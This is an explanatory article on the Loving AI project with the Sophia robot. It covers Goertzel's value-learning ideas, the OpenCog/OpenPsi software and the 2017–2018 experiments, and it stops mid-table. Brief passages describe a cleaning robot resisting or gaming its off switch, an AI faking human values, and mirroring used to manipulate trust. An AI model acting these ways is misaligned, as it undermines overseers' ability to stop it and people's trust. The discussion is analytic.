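# Julia Mossbridge and Ben Goertzel's work on loving AI and beneficial AGI

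## How Mossbridge and Goertzel came to work together

Loving AI was a research project to build software that conveys unconditional love to people. It mainly used Sophia, a humanoid robot with an expressive rubber face, built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The cognitive neuroscientist Julia Mossbridge led the project. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), was co-leader and lead AI adviser. AGI means systems that can learn and reason across many kinds of task as people do. The project used "unconditional love" to mean love without strings attached, which need not include approving of everything the loved person does. In *Loving AI*, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) aimed to use humanoid robots to express such love and to help people toward self-transcendence, the top stage of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's later hierarchy of needs, at which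 people look beyond themselves and care about others.

Mossbridge and Goertzel led the work together for different reasons. Mossbridge wanted more people to feel unconditional love and thought AI might provide it. Goertzel wanted AGI to turn out well for people and thought robots were a good way for it to learn what people value.

### Mossbridge and love as an "evolutionary hack"

Mossbridge studied neuroscience at Oberlin College and the University of California, San Francisco, and earned a doctorate in communication sciences and disorders at Northwestern University, according to a biography on the events site Gary's Guide. Much of her research is about how people perceive time, consciously and unconsciously. She also studies precognition, the disputed idea that people can sense events before they happen. By 2017 she directed the Innovation Lab at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS),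 a Californian organisation that researches consciousness.

Mossbridge's route into AI began with her view that scientists mostly ignore the inner influences on their work, such as emotional wellbeing and intuition. She argued in The Daily Beast's *Can Your Robot Love You?* (2017) that science depends on these influences as well as on money and equipment. She cared most about unconditional love, and wanted AGI developers to understand its power and AGI users to experience it.

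She also theorized that love helps people handle situations that hard-wired rules cannot cover. Evolution can hard-wire rules of the form "if this, then that", but only up to some limit of complexity, and cars, phones and drones have existed for almost no evolutionary time. In her account, love works like a sensor for unpredictable times. The feeling gives people energy and opens up problem-solving abilities they did not know they had, and they act in ways that help the species survive. She called this an "evolutionary hack" and thought that an AI with something like it would solve problems more creatively.

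This was a conjecture, and Mossbridge said she could be wrong. Her evidence was that people she had watched at work became more productive and creative when they experienced unconditional love. Worry about AI also motivated her. In the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Can Robots Teach You to Love?* (2018), a notice for a podcast interview, she said she was not an AI expert but a human being who saw AI's potential future "as being disastrous" and saw the project as a possible way to change it.

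### Goertzel's case for beneficial AGI

Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and taught at several universities before entering the software industry, according to the biography in Integral Life's *Ben Goertzel*. By his own account, he co-founded OpenCog, an open-source software framework for AGI research, in 2008. At the time of Loving AI he was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, where he led the software team behind Sophia. He had earlier been director of research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Goertzel also hoped for such AI but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to achieve it.

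Yudkowsky had discussed designs whose friendliness one could prove, but Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more intelligent than its makers. They argued that a proof would need large advances in mathematics, perhaps a formal description of the physical world, and a formal definition of friendliness, though moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. Goertzel and Pitt instead proposed nine measures to make friendliness more likely, including teaching a young AGI ethics through rich interaction with people and keeping the early stages of its self-improvement slow. They also wanted to build AGI sooner rather than later, before groups with little concern for ethics had the technical means to rush ahead.

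Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists or other malevolent people could copy an open-source AGI and turn it into something terribly destructive. In favor of openness, they cited their distrust of elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, and programmers' experience that public code gets far more criticism than private code. They added that secrecy protects less than it seems to, because outsiders can use force, a member can defect, and the group's own leaders can go bad. They called their preference for openness intuitive and thought it impossible to weigh the two sides rigorously.

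Goertzel later put the preference more firmly in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the text behind a petition, where he, Hibbard and colleagues wrote that AI should be "something the whole human race is doing for itself". They argued that openness would let the world's computer scientists find flaws, would expose AI that subtly persuades people to buy things or vote a certain way, and would let developers in poorer countries adapt the technology without waiting for a corporation to see a profit there.

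In 2017 Goertzel added a plan for spreading ownership through SingularityNET, a project he leads. It is a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. He told Bitcoin Magazine that he intended it as a platform where an AGI could emerge from the combination of many people and many human-made programs. Such a network might prevent one company or government from controlling AGI, but it would not by itself make an AGI care about anyone. Goertzel relied on the AGI's upbringing for that.

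Goertzel set out his argument about upbringing, the Value Learning Thesis, in a 2015 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. It concerns a system whose intelligence grows from below the human level up to it. Goertzel claimed that such a system will very likely come to hold some variety of human values sincerely if people teach it those values consistently and thoroughly, in real dealings with it, and if it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what they ask. He reasoned that human values are a tangle of beliefs and judgements, so a learner with limited resources will find it easier to hold them than to fake them. He compared this to how a web of lies soon becomes hard to keep up, and how people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it.

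Goertzel also proposed a companion claim, the Value Evolution Thesis. He expected that if such an AGI accepts that a mind can run on different physical hardware, and improves itself carefully, it will end up in roughly the same range of future states as humans who upgrade their own brains. He assumed that the resulting values would differ radically from today's, and this did not trouble him. As he understands it, beneficial AGI need not preserve current human values.

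Goertzel wrote both theses in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as power. Goertzel's reply is weak in its condition about computing power, because a system with capacity to spare could keep up the pretence, and the thesis offers no assurance about such a system. Goertzel granted that the thesis might hold for some designs more than for others. In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he described the two theses as "far from definitively proven", though more solid than Bostrom's.

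This teaching would happen through robots. Goertzel told The Nomad Magazine that no one has a codified list of the top fifty human values, so Sophia would have to absorb them by interacting with people socially and emotionally. He hoped to build a million simpler versions of the robot to collect such interactions. In a 2018 post, he wrote that robots like Sophia could bring beneficial general intelligence to the mass of humanity in a form that made it easy for people and AIs to understand each other's values and culture. But he and Pitt had already pointed out that human empathy has its roots in an infant's touch with its parents and in bodily rhythms such as breathing, and that a robot of plastic and metal has no such history. They therefore recommended giving an AGI explicit goals rather than closely copying human motivation.

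### OpenCog, and three ways to run Sophia

OpenCog was Goertzel's attempt at a system that could learn in this way. Its memory, the AtomSpace, is a weighted hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items and numbers mark how certain or important each piece of knowledge is. Several methods work on this shared memory, including probabilistic logic, evolutionary learning, pattern mining and neural networks. Programmers supply a few top-level goals. To find actions that will probably achieve them, the system estimates how likely a given procedure is to lead to a given goal in a given context, and it works out subgoals along the way. A component named OpenPsi models motivation and emotion and selects actions. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, Goertzel (2015) drew up a first list of goals that included joy, growth and choice for sentient beings everywhere,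 human pleasure and fulfilment, people's pleasure in the AGI itself, and the system's own survival, but not love. He expected joint activity with people to fill in these rough goals with subgoals that fit human nature. He also recognised that if its estimate of human fulfilment was too crude, the system might wrongly conclude that it was doing well. In 2015, OpenCog only partly implemented this design.

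Most of Sophia's public appearances used one of two systems simpler than OpenCog, which was still mostly a research tool. Goertzel described both in a 2018 post. One was a "timeline editor", in which staff wrote the robot's lines in advance for speeches and for some interviews with pre-agreed questions. The other was a chatbot that chose among many template replies based on the context and a limited understanding of what the person had said. It sometimes took a reply from the internet or generated one partly at random.

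Publicity obscured these differences. On American television David Hanson, the head of Hanson Robotics, agreed with a host who asked whether Sophia was "basically alive", and in October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. Goertzel was more cautious. He told Quartz that the chatbot was most like Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and that Sophia pieced phrases together to suit the context without understanding everything it said. National Geographic quoted him as saying "None of this is what I would call AGI", though he thought the way the robot combined perception, action and dialogue was at the cutting edge. It therefore matters which system controlled the robot in each Loving AI trial. The first trials, in September 2017, used a fairly simple chatbot script, and the team moved to OpenCog only for the larger round that followed.

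### The seed money and the talk in San Francisco

Mossbridge (2017) wrote in *Building What We Struggle to Be* that the project began when donors interested in unconditional love approached her with seed funding for a series of projects on its power. Some months earlier, she had told The Daily Beast that she had partnered with Goertzel and Eddie Monroe, an OpenCog researcher who went on to lead the technical work, and that the three had applied together for the first year's funding. The accounts differ slightly but are consistent if the donors came to her first and the three then formally applied, though she did not say so. She did not name the donors or give the amount, which she called tiny.

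Mossbridge reasoned that since human beings are not very good at unconditional love, perhaps AI could help people experience receiving it. She had some programming experience, but her training was in psychology and neuroscience, and she needed partners who were already building AGI. OpenCog was open source, its developers already meant it to be beneficial, and it was due to work with Hanson's robots. The project therefore became a collaboration between IONS, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation, and it was under way by January 2017. Mossbridge had little faith that the team could make people feel anything real, especially within a year.

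She and Goertzel presented the project together at an evening of Consciousness Hacking, a San Francisco group whose members use brain and heart sensors to study their own mental states. The Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Loving Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an April notice, had introduced the subject with the question "Can we create an Artificial Intelligence that loves, unconditionally?" Barbour reported on the evening in May 2017 in *Love in A.I* and described Hanson as supplying the body, Goertzel the mind and Mossbridge the heart.

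Mossbridge argued that people who interact with an AI in a loving state are likely to feel more unconditional love themselves, and then to do more for their own well-being and that of others. Goertzel described AGI as a combination of several learning and reasoning methods, in contrast to programs that do a single job. He thought AGI was coming in any case, but that its form was still undecided. People could engineer AI for combat, for brainwashing one another into buying things, or for compassionate help, he said, and open-source development would keep any one interest from skewing the result.

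The next difficulty was how to tell whether the program really loved or was only simulating love. Mossbridge replied that this is hard because "we don't know how to do this with other beings" either. She suggested that we must ultimately rely on trust, followed by further analysis.

She was right that nobody observes another person's love directly, but people have reasons to trust one another that don't apply to a robot. They share a biology and a kind of upbringing, and they can watch what a friend does when kindness is difficult. A machine designed to seem loving would have a loving manner whether or not there was anything behind it. Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis partly answers this problem, since it implies that for some systems faking values would be harder than having them. But it applies to a system that learns its values on the way to human-level intelligence. Sophia's chatbot was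 not such a system, and a template reply can imitate affection with almost no effort.

### Feeling loved and being able to love

Loving AI had two aims: to make an AI that leaves people feeling loved, and to make an AI that itself loves people. Whether the robot's love is genuine matters a great deal for the second aim and much less for the first. The project's leaders and partners switched freely between the two. In January 2017, Mossbridge told The Daily Beast that the team was thinking about how to program the experience of unconditional love and how to convey it to others. In September, she wrote that the goal of the dialogues was to help people feel loved. The 2018 IONS podcast notice describes AIs that "communicate" unconditional love in one sentence and AIs that "experience" it in another, and Integral Life introduced an interview with Mossbridge and Goertzel as a discussion of an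 "unconditional loving" module for AGIs.

Another IONS scientist, Delorme (2020), later gave the clearest statement of the hope for an AI that itself loves. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, he started from a known problem with off switches. A household robot whose only goal is to clean has a reason to resist being switched off. If its makers reward it for being off, it may press the switch itself as soon as it starts. Making it indifferent to the switch might work for one robot, but machines that copy themselves would probably not pass the trait on. Delorme proposed writing unconditional love for humans into the AI's utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, so that it would let people stop it, or stop itself, when it became dangerous. He conceded that no one knew whether this was possible. He suggested that such love might amount to a belief that "all is one", which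 is far from anything a programmer could specify.

Either aim could succeed without the other. A well-written script can make a lonely person feel loved, and an AGI that cared about people might not make them feel loved, for instance if it refused what they asked for. The aims also need different evidence. Researchers can use questionnaires and heart monitors to measure how a person felt after a conversation, but to learn whether an AI cares about people, they would have to find out what drives its behaviour, especially when caring conflicts with its other goals. Goertzel's idea of value learning could in principle serve both aims, because conversations that comfort people could also teach the machine. That would require a system that learned from its conversations, but in 2017 Sophia was choosing its replies from a list.

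## The first experiment with Sophia in Hong Kong, 2017

In September 2017 the Loving AI team tried its software on ten people in Hong Kong, some at Hanson Robotics and some at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The team reported this pilot that month. The following year it reported a first full experiment, with 26 people. Both studies measured whether people felt more loving after talking with Sophia than before.

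### Why the team began at the top of Maslow's hierarchy

Maslow ranked human needs from physiological needs through safety, love and belonging, esteem and self-actualisation to self-transcendence. Goertzel and colleagues argued that progress at the top of this list can also improve well-being lower down, though they granted that there was a case for starting a helpful robot on lower needs, with practical help or company for the lonely. They cited studies of people with serious illnesses and people without homes, in which self-transcendence was associated with better coping. They also cited a study of a year-long community programme, in which people who participated more had greater improvements in physical and emotional health, and growth in self-transcendence statistically accounted for the link. Delorme, the IONS scientist, co-wrote the study of the community programme.

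This evidence is mostly correlational, and people whose health improves may find it easier to look beyond themselves. A year is also much longer than a 15-minute talk with a robot. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* (2018), argued that even brief self-transcendent states benefit people, but one of the studies they cited was about mystical experiences on the drug psilocybin, which are far more intense than most conversations. They used a robot with a face because meditation, deep listening and eye-gazing reportedly help people reach such states, and students traditionally begin these practices in sight of a teacher.

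### What happened in a session

The team approached students at the university and workers at Science Park, a technology campus. Each participant signed a consent form, put on a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat throughout, and filled in four online questionnaires. These covered personal details, feelings of love and self-transcendence, mood, and resilience. The participant then talked with Sophia for 10 to 15 minutes in a private room, where a videographer filmed them while team members followed the transcript from outside. Afterwards the participant answered the same questionnaires, took off the strap and discussed the experience with the team.

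Mossbridge wrote that participants did not know the team hoped to increase loving feelings, and that the robot never mentioned love. But the participants had just answered a questionnaire about love, so some could have guessed the team's aim.

The script combined questions about awareness and emotions with guided meditation, visualisation and relaxation. The exercises came from iConscious, a model in which people develop through stages of consciousness. Ted Strauss and Carole Griggs, who co-created the model, wrote the meditations and conversations. In *LovingAI*, Griggs described the task as writing conversations that expressed unconditional love and helped people become more aware. At a public meditation that December, a Quartz reporter heard Sophia tell a woman with closed eyes, "See if you notice the feeling of silent, empty space." The reporter found the event "a little hokey" but was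 surprised by how warmly people treated the robot and how readily they forgave its irrelevant answers.

### The software

When a participant spoke, Google's speech recognition service turned the sound into text. In *Sophia Robot*, Riccio (2021), a former creative director at Hanson Robotics, quoted a colleague as saying that the text came back in lower case without punctuation, and that the system worked poorly with long sentences and non-American accents. These limitations mattered in Hong Kong, where 16 of the 26 participants in the full experiment spoke English as a second language.

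The text then went to ChatScript, a scripting language that takes in a user's text and generates a text response (Wilcox, 2011, *ChatScript User's Manual*). People write its rules in advance. In an example from the documentation, the words "I like spinach" trigger a question about Popeye cartoons, and further rules cover the possible answers. The rules for Loving AI also selected the robot's emotional expressions and the next exercise. During an exercise, the program paused after each instruction for a set time, or until the participant spoke, and then gave the next one.

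The robot's face also copied the participant's. A camera in its chest tracked the person's facial features, and the software immediately reproduced their movements as well as it could. The software did not identify the emotion a movement expressed; the team added a network for that in the second experiment. Mossbridge and colleagues hoped that this mirroring would stimulate mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person performs an action and when they see someone else perform it, and that may contribute to empathy. They acknowledged that they had not tested this.

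OpenCog had at most a small part in these conversations. In 2017 Goertzel and colleagues named it beside ChatScript as a source of the robot's intelligence and described new work on its OpenPsi component, but wrote that the pilot used only some of their OpenCog work and that fuller integration would be their main technical task for the next six months. The following June, Goertzel described the pilot's control system as a "relatively simple chat-bot type control script" that worked well enough for such a narrow task. Mossbridge and colleagues named ChatScript as the dialogue engine for the first experiment. The code history is consistent with this, since programmers created OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), a conversion of the ChatScript dialogues to OpenCog's own dialogue system, Ghost, only in May 2018.

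Two other accounts give OpenCog a larger role. Mossbridge wrote years later, in Big Think's *Let’s have her mirror everything but anger and disgust*, that the team worked within OpenPsi in 2017. *Examples of Applications*, a guide to social robotics software, lists Ghost for both the 2017 and 2018 trials. Both treat the two experiments together, which probably explains the difference. The 2018 descriptions are closer to the events and more specific, so they are more reliable on this point.

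### Blink mirroring and the eight-minute silence

The team was still changing the robot during the pilot. An engineer added facial mirroring the day before the first session. The night before the last three participants came, the team added blink mirroring, because people who blink in time with each other tend to feel closer. Mossbridge thought it was a huge improvement and recalled that these three participants reported the strongest connection with the robot. This is weak evidence, because the group was so small and the team knew its sessions included blink mirroring.

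Eddie Monroe, the technical lead, described the second-to-last session. Monroe was chatting with colleagues in the hall, then looked at the transcript and saw that nobody had spoken for eight minutes. The program should have given its next instruction long before. Refreshing the browser that controlled the robot did not help. Through a window in the door, Monroe saw the participant sitting with closed eyes and looking serene. Sophia sat opposite with its eyes closed too, because the new software was copying the participant's eyelids. Monroe had never seen the robot do this before. The team hesitated to interrupt but eventually prompted the robot to continue, and the pauses worked properly from then on.

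The participant later called the experience transcendent. Monroe remembered them crossing the room as if walking on the moon, and smiling into the robot's eyes during the interview afterwards. No one found out what had caused the fault, but Monroe suspected that it might have made the experience more profound.

If Monroe was right, the conversation may have mattered less than the team supposed. The pilot's most intense experience came in a session where the program failed to speak for about half the planned time. The participant could not see the robot mirroring them while their eyes were closed. Sophia's earlier guidance and attention may have prepared them for the silence, but sitting quietly for eight minutes with closed eyes is a meditation even without a robot's guidance.

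### The results

In the pilot, participants reported more loving feelings after the conversation, more unconditional love for robots in particular, and a more pleasant mood. Their arousal, meaning how alert or stirred up they felt, did not change. The average time between their heartbeats grew longer, and Mossbridge reported that heart rate fell in all ten participants. One participant had written "AI IS FAKE" on the first questionnaire and said afterwards that they felt disconnected from Sophia, but their heart rate still fell and their score for love rose. Mossbridge said the participant "didn't want to be affected, but he was," and took this as a sign that the effect was real.

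Goertzel and colleagues called the pilot "an exciting success", but also "preliminary and inconclusive", because it was very small and had no matched control group. The full experiment had more people but still no control group. Mossbridge and colleagues compared each person's scores before and after the conversation:

| Measure | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loving feelings | Increase | below 0.002 |
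| Unconditional love | Increase | below 0.02 |
| Pleasant mood | Increase | below 0.005 |
| Heart rate variability, two measures | Increase | below 0.02 for both |
| Arousal | Decrease, not significant | above 0.40 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the conversation period made no difference on average. "Loving feelings" meant love for people beyond one's immediate family, and "unconditional love" covered other people, animals and objects, including robots. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, increased, and the team interpreted this as a sign that participants were under less mental load.

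The increases in love and pleasant mood are unlikely to be due to chance. They would remain significant under a strict correction for testing six measures, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The p-value limits reported for unconditional love and heart rate variability are not precise enough to determine whether those results would also remain significant. The team did not report the size of any of the changes, so the increase in love could have been large or small. The team had also planned to report changes in resilience and to have independent reviewers rate participants' emotions from the videos, but neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper includes these results.

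It is unclear whether the 26 people include the ten from the pilot. Both groups took part at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, beginning in September 2017. Looking back in June 2018, Goertzel mentioned only the pilot and the larger round then under way in California, which suggests that he saw the Hong Kong sessions as one study. But the researchers had planned more experiments for later in 2017, and other details suggest separate groups. Mossbridge wrote that the pilot participants were unpaid, while the 26 received 40 Hong Kong dollars, about five US dollars. The 2018 description of the robot includes blink mirroring, which the robot did not do with the first seven pilot participants. If the 26 do include the ten, the full experiment does not independently confirm the pilot.

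### Other explanations for the change

These results show that people changed between the two questionnaires, but not that Sophia caused the change. Participants put on a heart monitor and waited to meet a famous robot, some of them visibly excited, and then sat down and meditated. Almost anyone's heart would slow over that time. Slow breathing also tends to increase heart rate variability, whoever or whatever gives the instructions. The meditation or the novelty of the meeting could have made people feel more loving, and some participants may have wanted to please a friendly team that had just asked them about love.

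The researchers had a reply to the last of these explanations. They thought it was good that arousal had not changed, because if every score had moved in a positive direction, they would have worried that participants were telling them what they wanted to hear. The unchanged score is some evidence that participants weren't simply marking everything higher. But high arousal is not obviously good, and someone trying to please the makers of a meditation robot would have had no reason to report more of it. A sample of ten could also easily miss a real change.

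The team's 2018 paper weakens the argument further. In it, Mossbridge and colleagues hypothesised, among other things, that arousal would fall, and they counted this as unconfirmed when the fall was not significant. In 2017 the team had treated much the same result as reassuring. The lack of a significant fall cannot be strong evidence for the theory if a significant fall would also have counted in its favour.

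The heart data are less likely to reflect a wish to please the team, because people cannot easily slow their hearts to be polite, but sitting still and meditating could still explain them. Quiet sitting is unlikely to explain the reported increase in love for robots, though politeness towards the people who built one might. To separate these explanations, the team needed to randomly assign other people to hear the same exercises from a recording, a human teacher, or Sophia with the mirroring switched off. The second experiment included a comparison of this kind, between versions with and without a face.

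### Acceptance, patience and the "perfect mirror"

Watching the sessions changed how Goertzel described the project. He had started with the idea of AIs that express unconditional love, and now listed three more modest things a robot could offer. It could accept people without making them feel judged, sometimes better than other people can. It could help them patiently with mental and physical tensions, since it never gets bored. It could also give them the feeling of being seen, even when it did not fully understand them, partly by mirroring them and following them with its gaze. He also had what he called a more cosmic interpretation, in which people working through the exercises felt the universe's love for them, though the three benefits do not depend on it.

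Mossbridge thought Sophia had come close to being a "perfect mirror", though the team had not set out to build one. A perfect mirror, in her account, sets aside its own thoughts and feelings, does not judge the other person's, and listens carefully enough to match their tone and content. It accepts the person as they are, without trying to fix them, while still believing that their hopes for change can come true. She thought very few people, perhaps none, were perfect mirrors.

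Sophia met the first two conditions easily, because it had no thoughts to set aside and no opinions about anyone. It met the third only in part, because the software copied faces well but the replies sometimes made no sense. For the remaining conditions, the robot could not believe in anyone's hopes, and its script led people through exercises meant to change them. Participants nevertheless told the team that they felt safe because the robot had no hidden motives. Goertzel's list fits the experiment better, because it describes what people experienced and does not require the robot to have any attitude towards them.

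The team had not expected people to come to love the robot. Mossbridge explained to Baer (2017) that "love arises when we feel loved". Baer objected that Sophia could not return the affection. Mossbridge replied that her pet lizard seemed to love her, and that holding it felt good even though she assumed she was just a blur that brought it crickets. She added that the gears visible in Sophia's head constantly reminded people that they were talking to a machine.

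Participants could see Sophia's gears, and the robot had no hidden motives, but its designers did not tell participants their aim until afterwards. Their aim was kind, but a company could use the same mirroring to win people's trust and then sell them something. Mossbridge later warned in Big Think that people can use mirroring to manipulate trust in AI. She thought the people most at risk were those who have little insight into their own emotions and do not believe that anyone could manipulate them.

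## The second experiment and the move to OpenCog, 2018

In June 2018 the Loving AI team ran a second experiment at Sofia University in Palo Alto, California. Conversations now lasted about 25 minutes instead of 15, and the software classified participants' emotions from their faces. Some participants talked with Sophia, some with an animated Sophia on a laptop, and some with only the voice, which let the team compare versions of the technology for the first time.

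OpenCog also replaced ChatScript as the control system. Goertzel said it let the team combine perception, action and language more flexibly, but acknowledged that this was "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog". The robot still spoke lines that people had written in advance, but the software picked among them differently.

### How OpenPsi selects an action

OpenPsi, OpenCog's model of motivation and emotion, directed the conversations. Each of its goals has an urge level, a number for how important that goal is to the system at the moment. Mossbridge and colleagues gave the form of its rules as "Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction", meaning that a certain action in a certain situation will satisfy a certain goal. OpenPsi looks for the action that will best satisfy the goals with the highest urges. In Loving AI, the goals were mostly parts of the conversation, the contexts were the participant's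 words and expressions, and the actions were Sophia's replies and expressions.

This example of one turn of dialogue uses invented goals and numbers. Sophia has offered a meditation, and the participant answers, "Maybe. It's been a stressful week." The table gives the urge of each goal and how far each of Sophia's two possible replies would probably satisfy it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Urge | Begin the meditation | Ask about the week |
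|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the person into meditation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Let the person talk about feelings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Keep the conversation going | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A simple way to score a reply is to multiply each goal's urge by how much the reply is expected to satisfy that goal, then add the results. Beginning the meditation scores 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.37, and asking about the week scores 0.08 + 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.67. Sophia asks about the week, even though meditation is the most urgent goal, because a hesitant person will probably not meditate well.

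Suppose the participant then talks for a while and says they are ready. The urge to let them talk falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The context has changed too, so beginning the meditation would now satisfy the first goal by 0.9 instead of 0.3. The meditation's score rises to 0.81, while another question about the week would score 0.31, so Sophia begins the meditation.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's account of the wider OpenCog design, uses rules of the same form. People wrote the rules for the Loving AI dialogues, but the system in the wider design is supposed to learn its own.

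### From Psi theory to OpenPsi

OpenPsi descends from Psi theory, a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner of the University of Bamberg about how people choose intentions, regulate their actions and have emotions. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, turned it into MicroPsi, a framework for simulating agents that explore virtual worlds, whose first version dates from 2003 to 2007. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) dated Dörner's theory to publications of 1999 and 2002. Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller (2011) brought the theory into OpenCog in *OpenPsi*. A later journal article by Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, also titled *OpenPsi*, used the model to control a virtual robot in a game. Gino Yu, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University professor who worked with the team on the 2017 pilot, co-wrote that article.

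Psi theory treats an emotion as a pattern in how the mind is working rather than as a separate part of it. The pattern includes how aroused the mind is, how much detail it takes in, how easily it switches goals, and whether things feel good or bad. For Loving AI, Goertzel and colleagues added ideas from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who holds that emotions begin when people appraise an event against their needs, goals and values. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on OpenCog's successor, called this line of work "in some ways crude and oversimplified" but defended it as an adequate explanation of how emotions connect to the rest of a cognitive system, and as a way to give AGI rough analogues of human emotions where designers want them.

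The 2018 Loving AI sessions seem to have used little of this emotional theory. Mossbridge and colleagues described goals, urges and rules, and called the result "relatively simple rule-based AI". Sophia's expressions came mainly from the mirroring software. Sophia usually smiled because the participant had smiled, so the smile was not evidence that the robot had its own emotion.

OpenCog's own programmers also criticized OpenPsi. In March 2018 a user, CICS-Oleg, could not get its examples to run and opened a discussion, *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand* (2018). A developer, linas, replied that OpenPsi was an "ongoing experiment" that had tangled a general method for selecting rules with a "very naive" model of human psychology. Another developer, amebel, answered that the code already kept the two apart. Linas was still unconvinced in November, and added that no adequate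 documentation explained what OpenPsi was or how it worked.

A programmer raised a more specific problem the following year in *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019). If two rules share an action, OpenPsi treats the action as serving both rules' goals, whichever rule led to it. In the invented example, a question about the week might let a tired person talk about their feelings but irritate someone who has just asked to start. OpenPsi would credit the question with the same benefit in both cases. This may not have mattered much in a short guided session, but it would matter a great deal for a robot that had to judge what a person needed.

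Goertzel has kept developing the approach. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, redesigned OpenPsi for agents that mainly talk. Their formula for the urge of need *i* is

urgeᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(targetᵢ − levelᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the need's basic importance and φᵢ is a curve that can make large gaps count for much more than small ones. One of the needs is nurturing. The agent tries to keep it within an acceptable range and does not maximise it, because an agent that tried to nurture people without limit would be a "pathological caretaker". One of the paper's two example agents is for contemplative dialogue, much like the Sophia of 2018.

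### Ghost and the scripted words

OpenCog developers describe Ghost, OpenCog's dialogue system, as a chatbot that is compatible with ChatScript but can also take in visual input and control a robot's movements. For Loving AI, Ghost held a fixed collection of phrases, sounds and facial movements. It turned the script into OpenPsi rules, and OpenPsi selected among them.

The team assembled this software quickly. Programmers began converting the dialogues to Ghost on 3 May 2018, and on 14 May they created OpenCog's *ghost_bridge* (2018), the link between Ghost and Hanson's robot software. The experiment took place in June.

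Participants could choose among several activities, but the dialogue steered them into two guided meditations, the second deeper than the first. Afterwards, many chose a "deep listening" session, in which they told Sophia private thoughts while the robot nodded and sometimes asked for more. Mossbridge recalled in Big Think that some felt more comfortable with Sophia than with a human. The team released videos of three complete sessions, all with obvious errors, and all three participants reported more loving feelings afterwards. Stone (2018), a reporter who tried the system that summer, wrote in *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia’s Robot Love* that the robot followed her with its eyes and smiled back at her but called her "Error" because it had not recognised the name Zara.

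### Detecting and mirroring emotions

In the first experiment, Sophia had copied facial movements without classifying them. The second used a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns visual patterns from labelled images. The team trained it on two public collections, one of 593 sequences of faces moving from a neutral pose to a full expression, and one of 28,709 images from Google searches, which human labellers had checked. The network took a small cropped image of each face and the positions of 68 facial landmarks, and gave a probability for each of seven states: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral.

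The network correctly classified 63.17% of the images that the team had held back from training. Random guessing among seven equally common states would be right about 14% of the time. The network did best on happy faces. Nobody reported its accuracy on the participants themselves, who spent much of the session talking or sitting with their eyes closed, so they may have looked quite different from the faces in the training images.

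Cameras in the robot's eyes, or the laptop's webcam, supplied the video. The software picked the most probable emotion and showed a matching expression on Sophia's face or the avatar's, at a similar intensity. The expression built up gradually and peaked about two seconds after the participant's. The software no longer mirrored blinks or closed eyes, although Mossbridge had thought blink mirroring was a huge improvement in the pilot.

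Two accounts seem to differ on which emotions the robot mirrored. Mossbridge and colleagues wrote in 2018 that its responses matched whichever of the seven emotions was strongest. In her later essay, Mossbridge wrote that the rule was to mirror "everything but anger and disgust". Sophia responded to those two with sadness or a neutral expression, because the team thought these often follow anger and disgust. The accounts are consistent if "matching" meant giving a suitable response and not always the same expression, but that meaning is not clear from the paper alone. The difference affects how to interpret the results because people also tend to copy facial expressions. If Sophia looked sad when people were angry, some of the later rise in their sadness could have been a response to the robot.

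The team also checked how closely Sophia's expressions had followed each participant's by running the emotion network on simultaneous videos of both. The closeness of the match for the seven emotions together predicted about 68% of the variation in how much people's moods improved (r² = 0.676, p below 0.008), though using seven predictors in such a small sample will make this figure too high. Closer mirroring of surprise went with a more pleasant mood, but closer mirroring of fear, one of the emotions the team had chosen to mirror, went with a less pleasant one.

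Hanson Robotics' *The Making of Sophia* later reported that conversations were more pleasant when the robot failed to mimic fear. Designers may do well to avoid fear mirroring, but the team did not test this by switching it on for some people and off for others. People who often looked frightened may have given the robot more fear to copy and also enjoyed the session less.

### What changed during the sessions

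The paper's abstract lists 35 participants and its text lists 36, probably because one person's data were missing from the analysis. Participants filled in questionnaires about mood and love before and after the conversation, as in Hong Kong.

| Measure | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loving feelings | Increase | below 0.05 |
| Unconditional love | Increase | below 0.008 |
| Pleasant mood | Increase, not significant | above 0.65, or above 0.20 without one outlier |
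| Arousal | Decrease, not significant | above 0.35 |
| Detected anger | Decrease | below 0.000002 |
| Detected disgust | Decrease | below 0.03 |
| Detected surprise | Decrease, borderline | below 0.075 |
| Detected fear | Decrease, not significant | not given |
| Detected sadness | Increase | below 0.005 |

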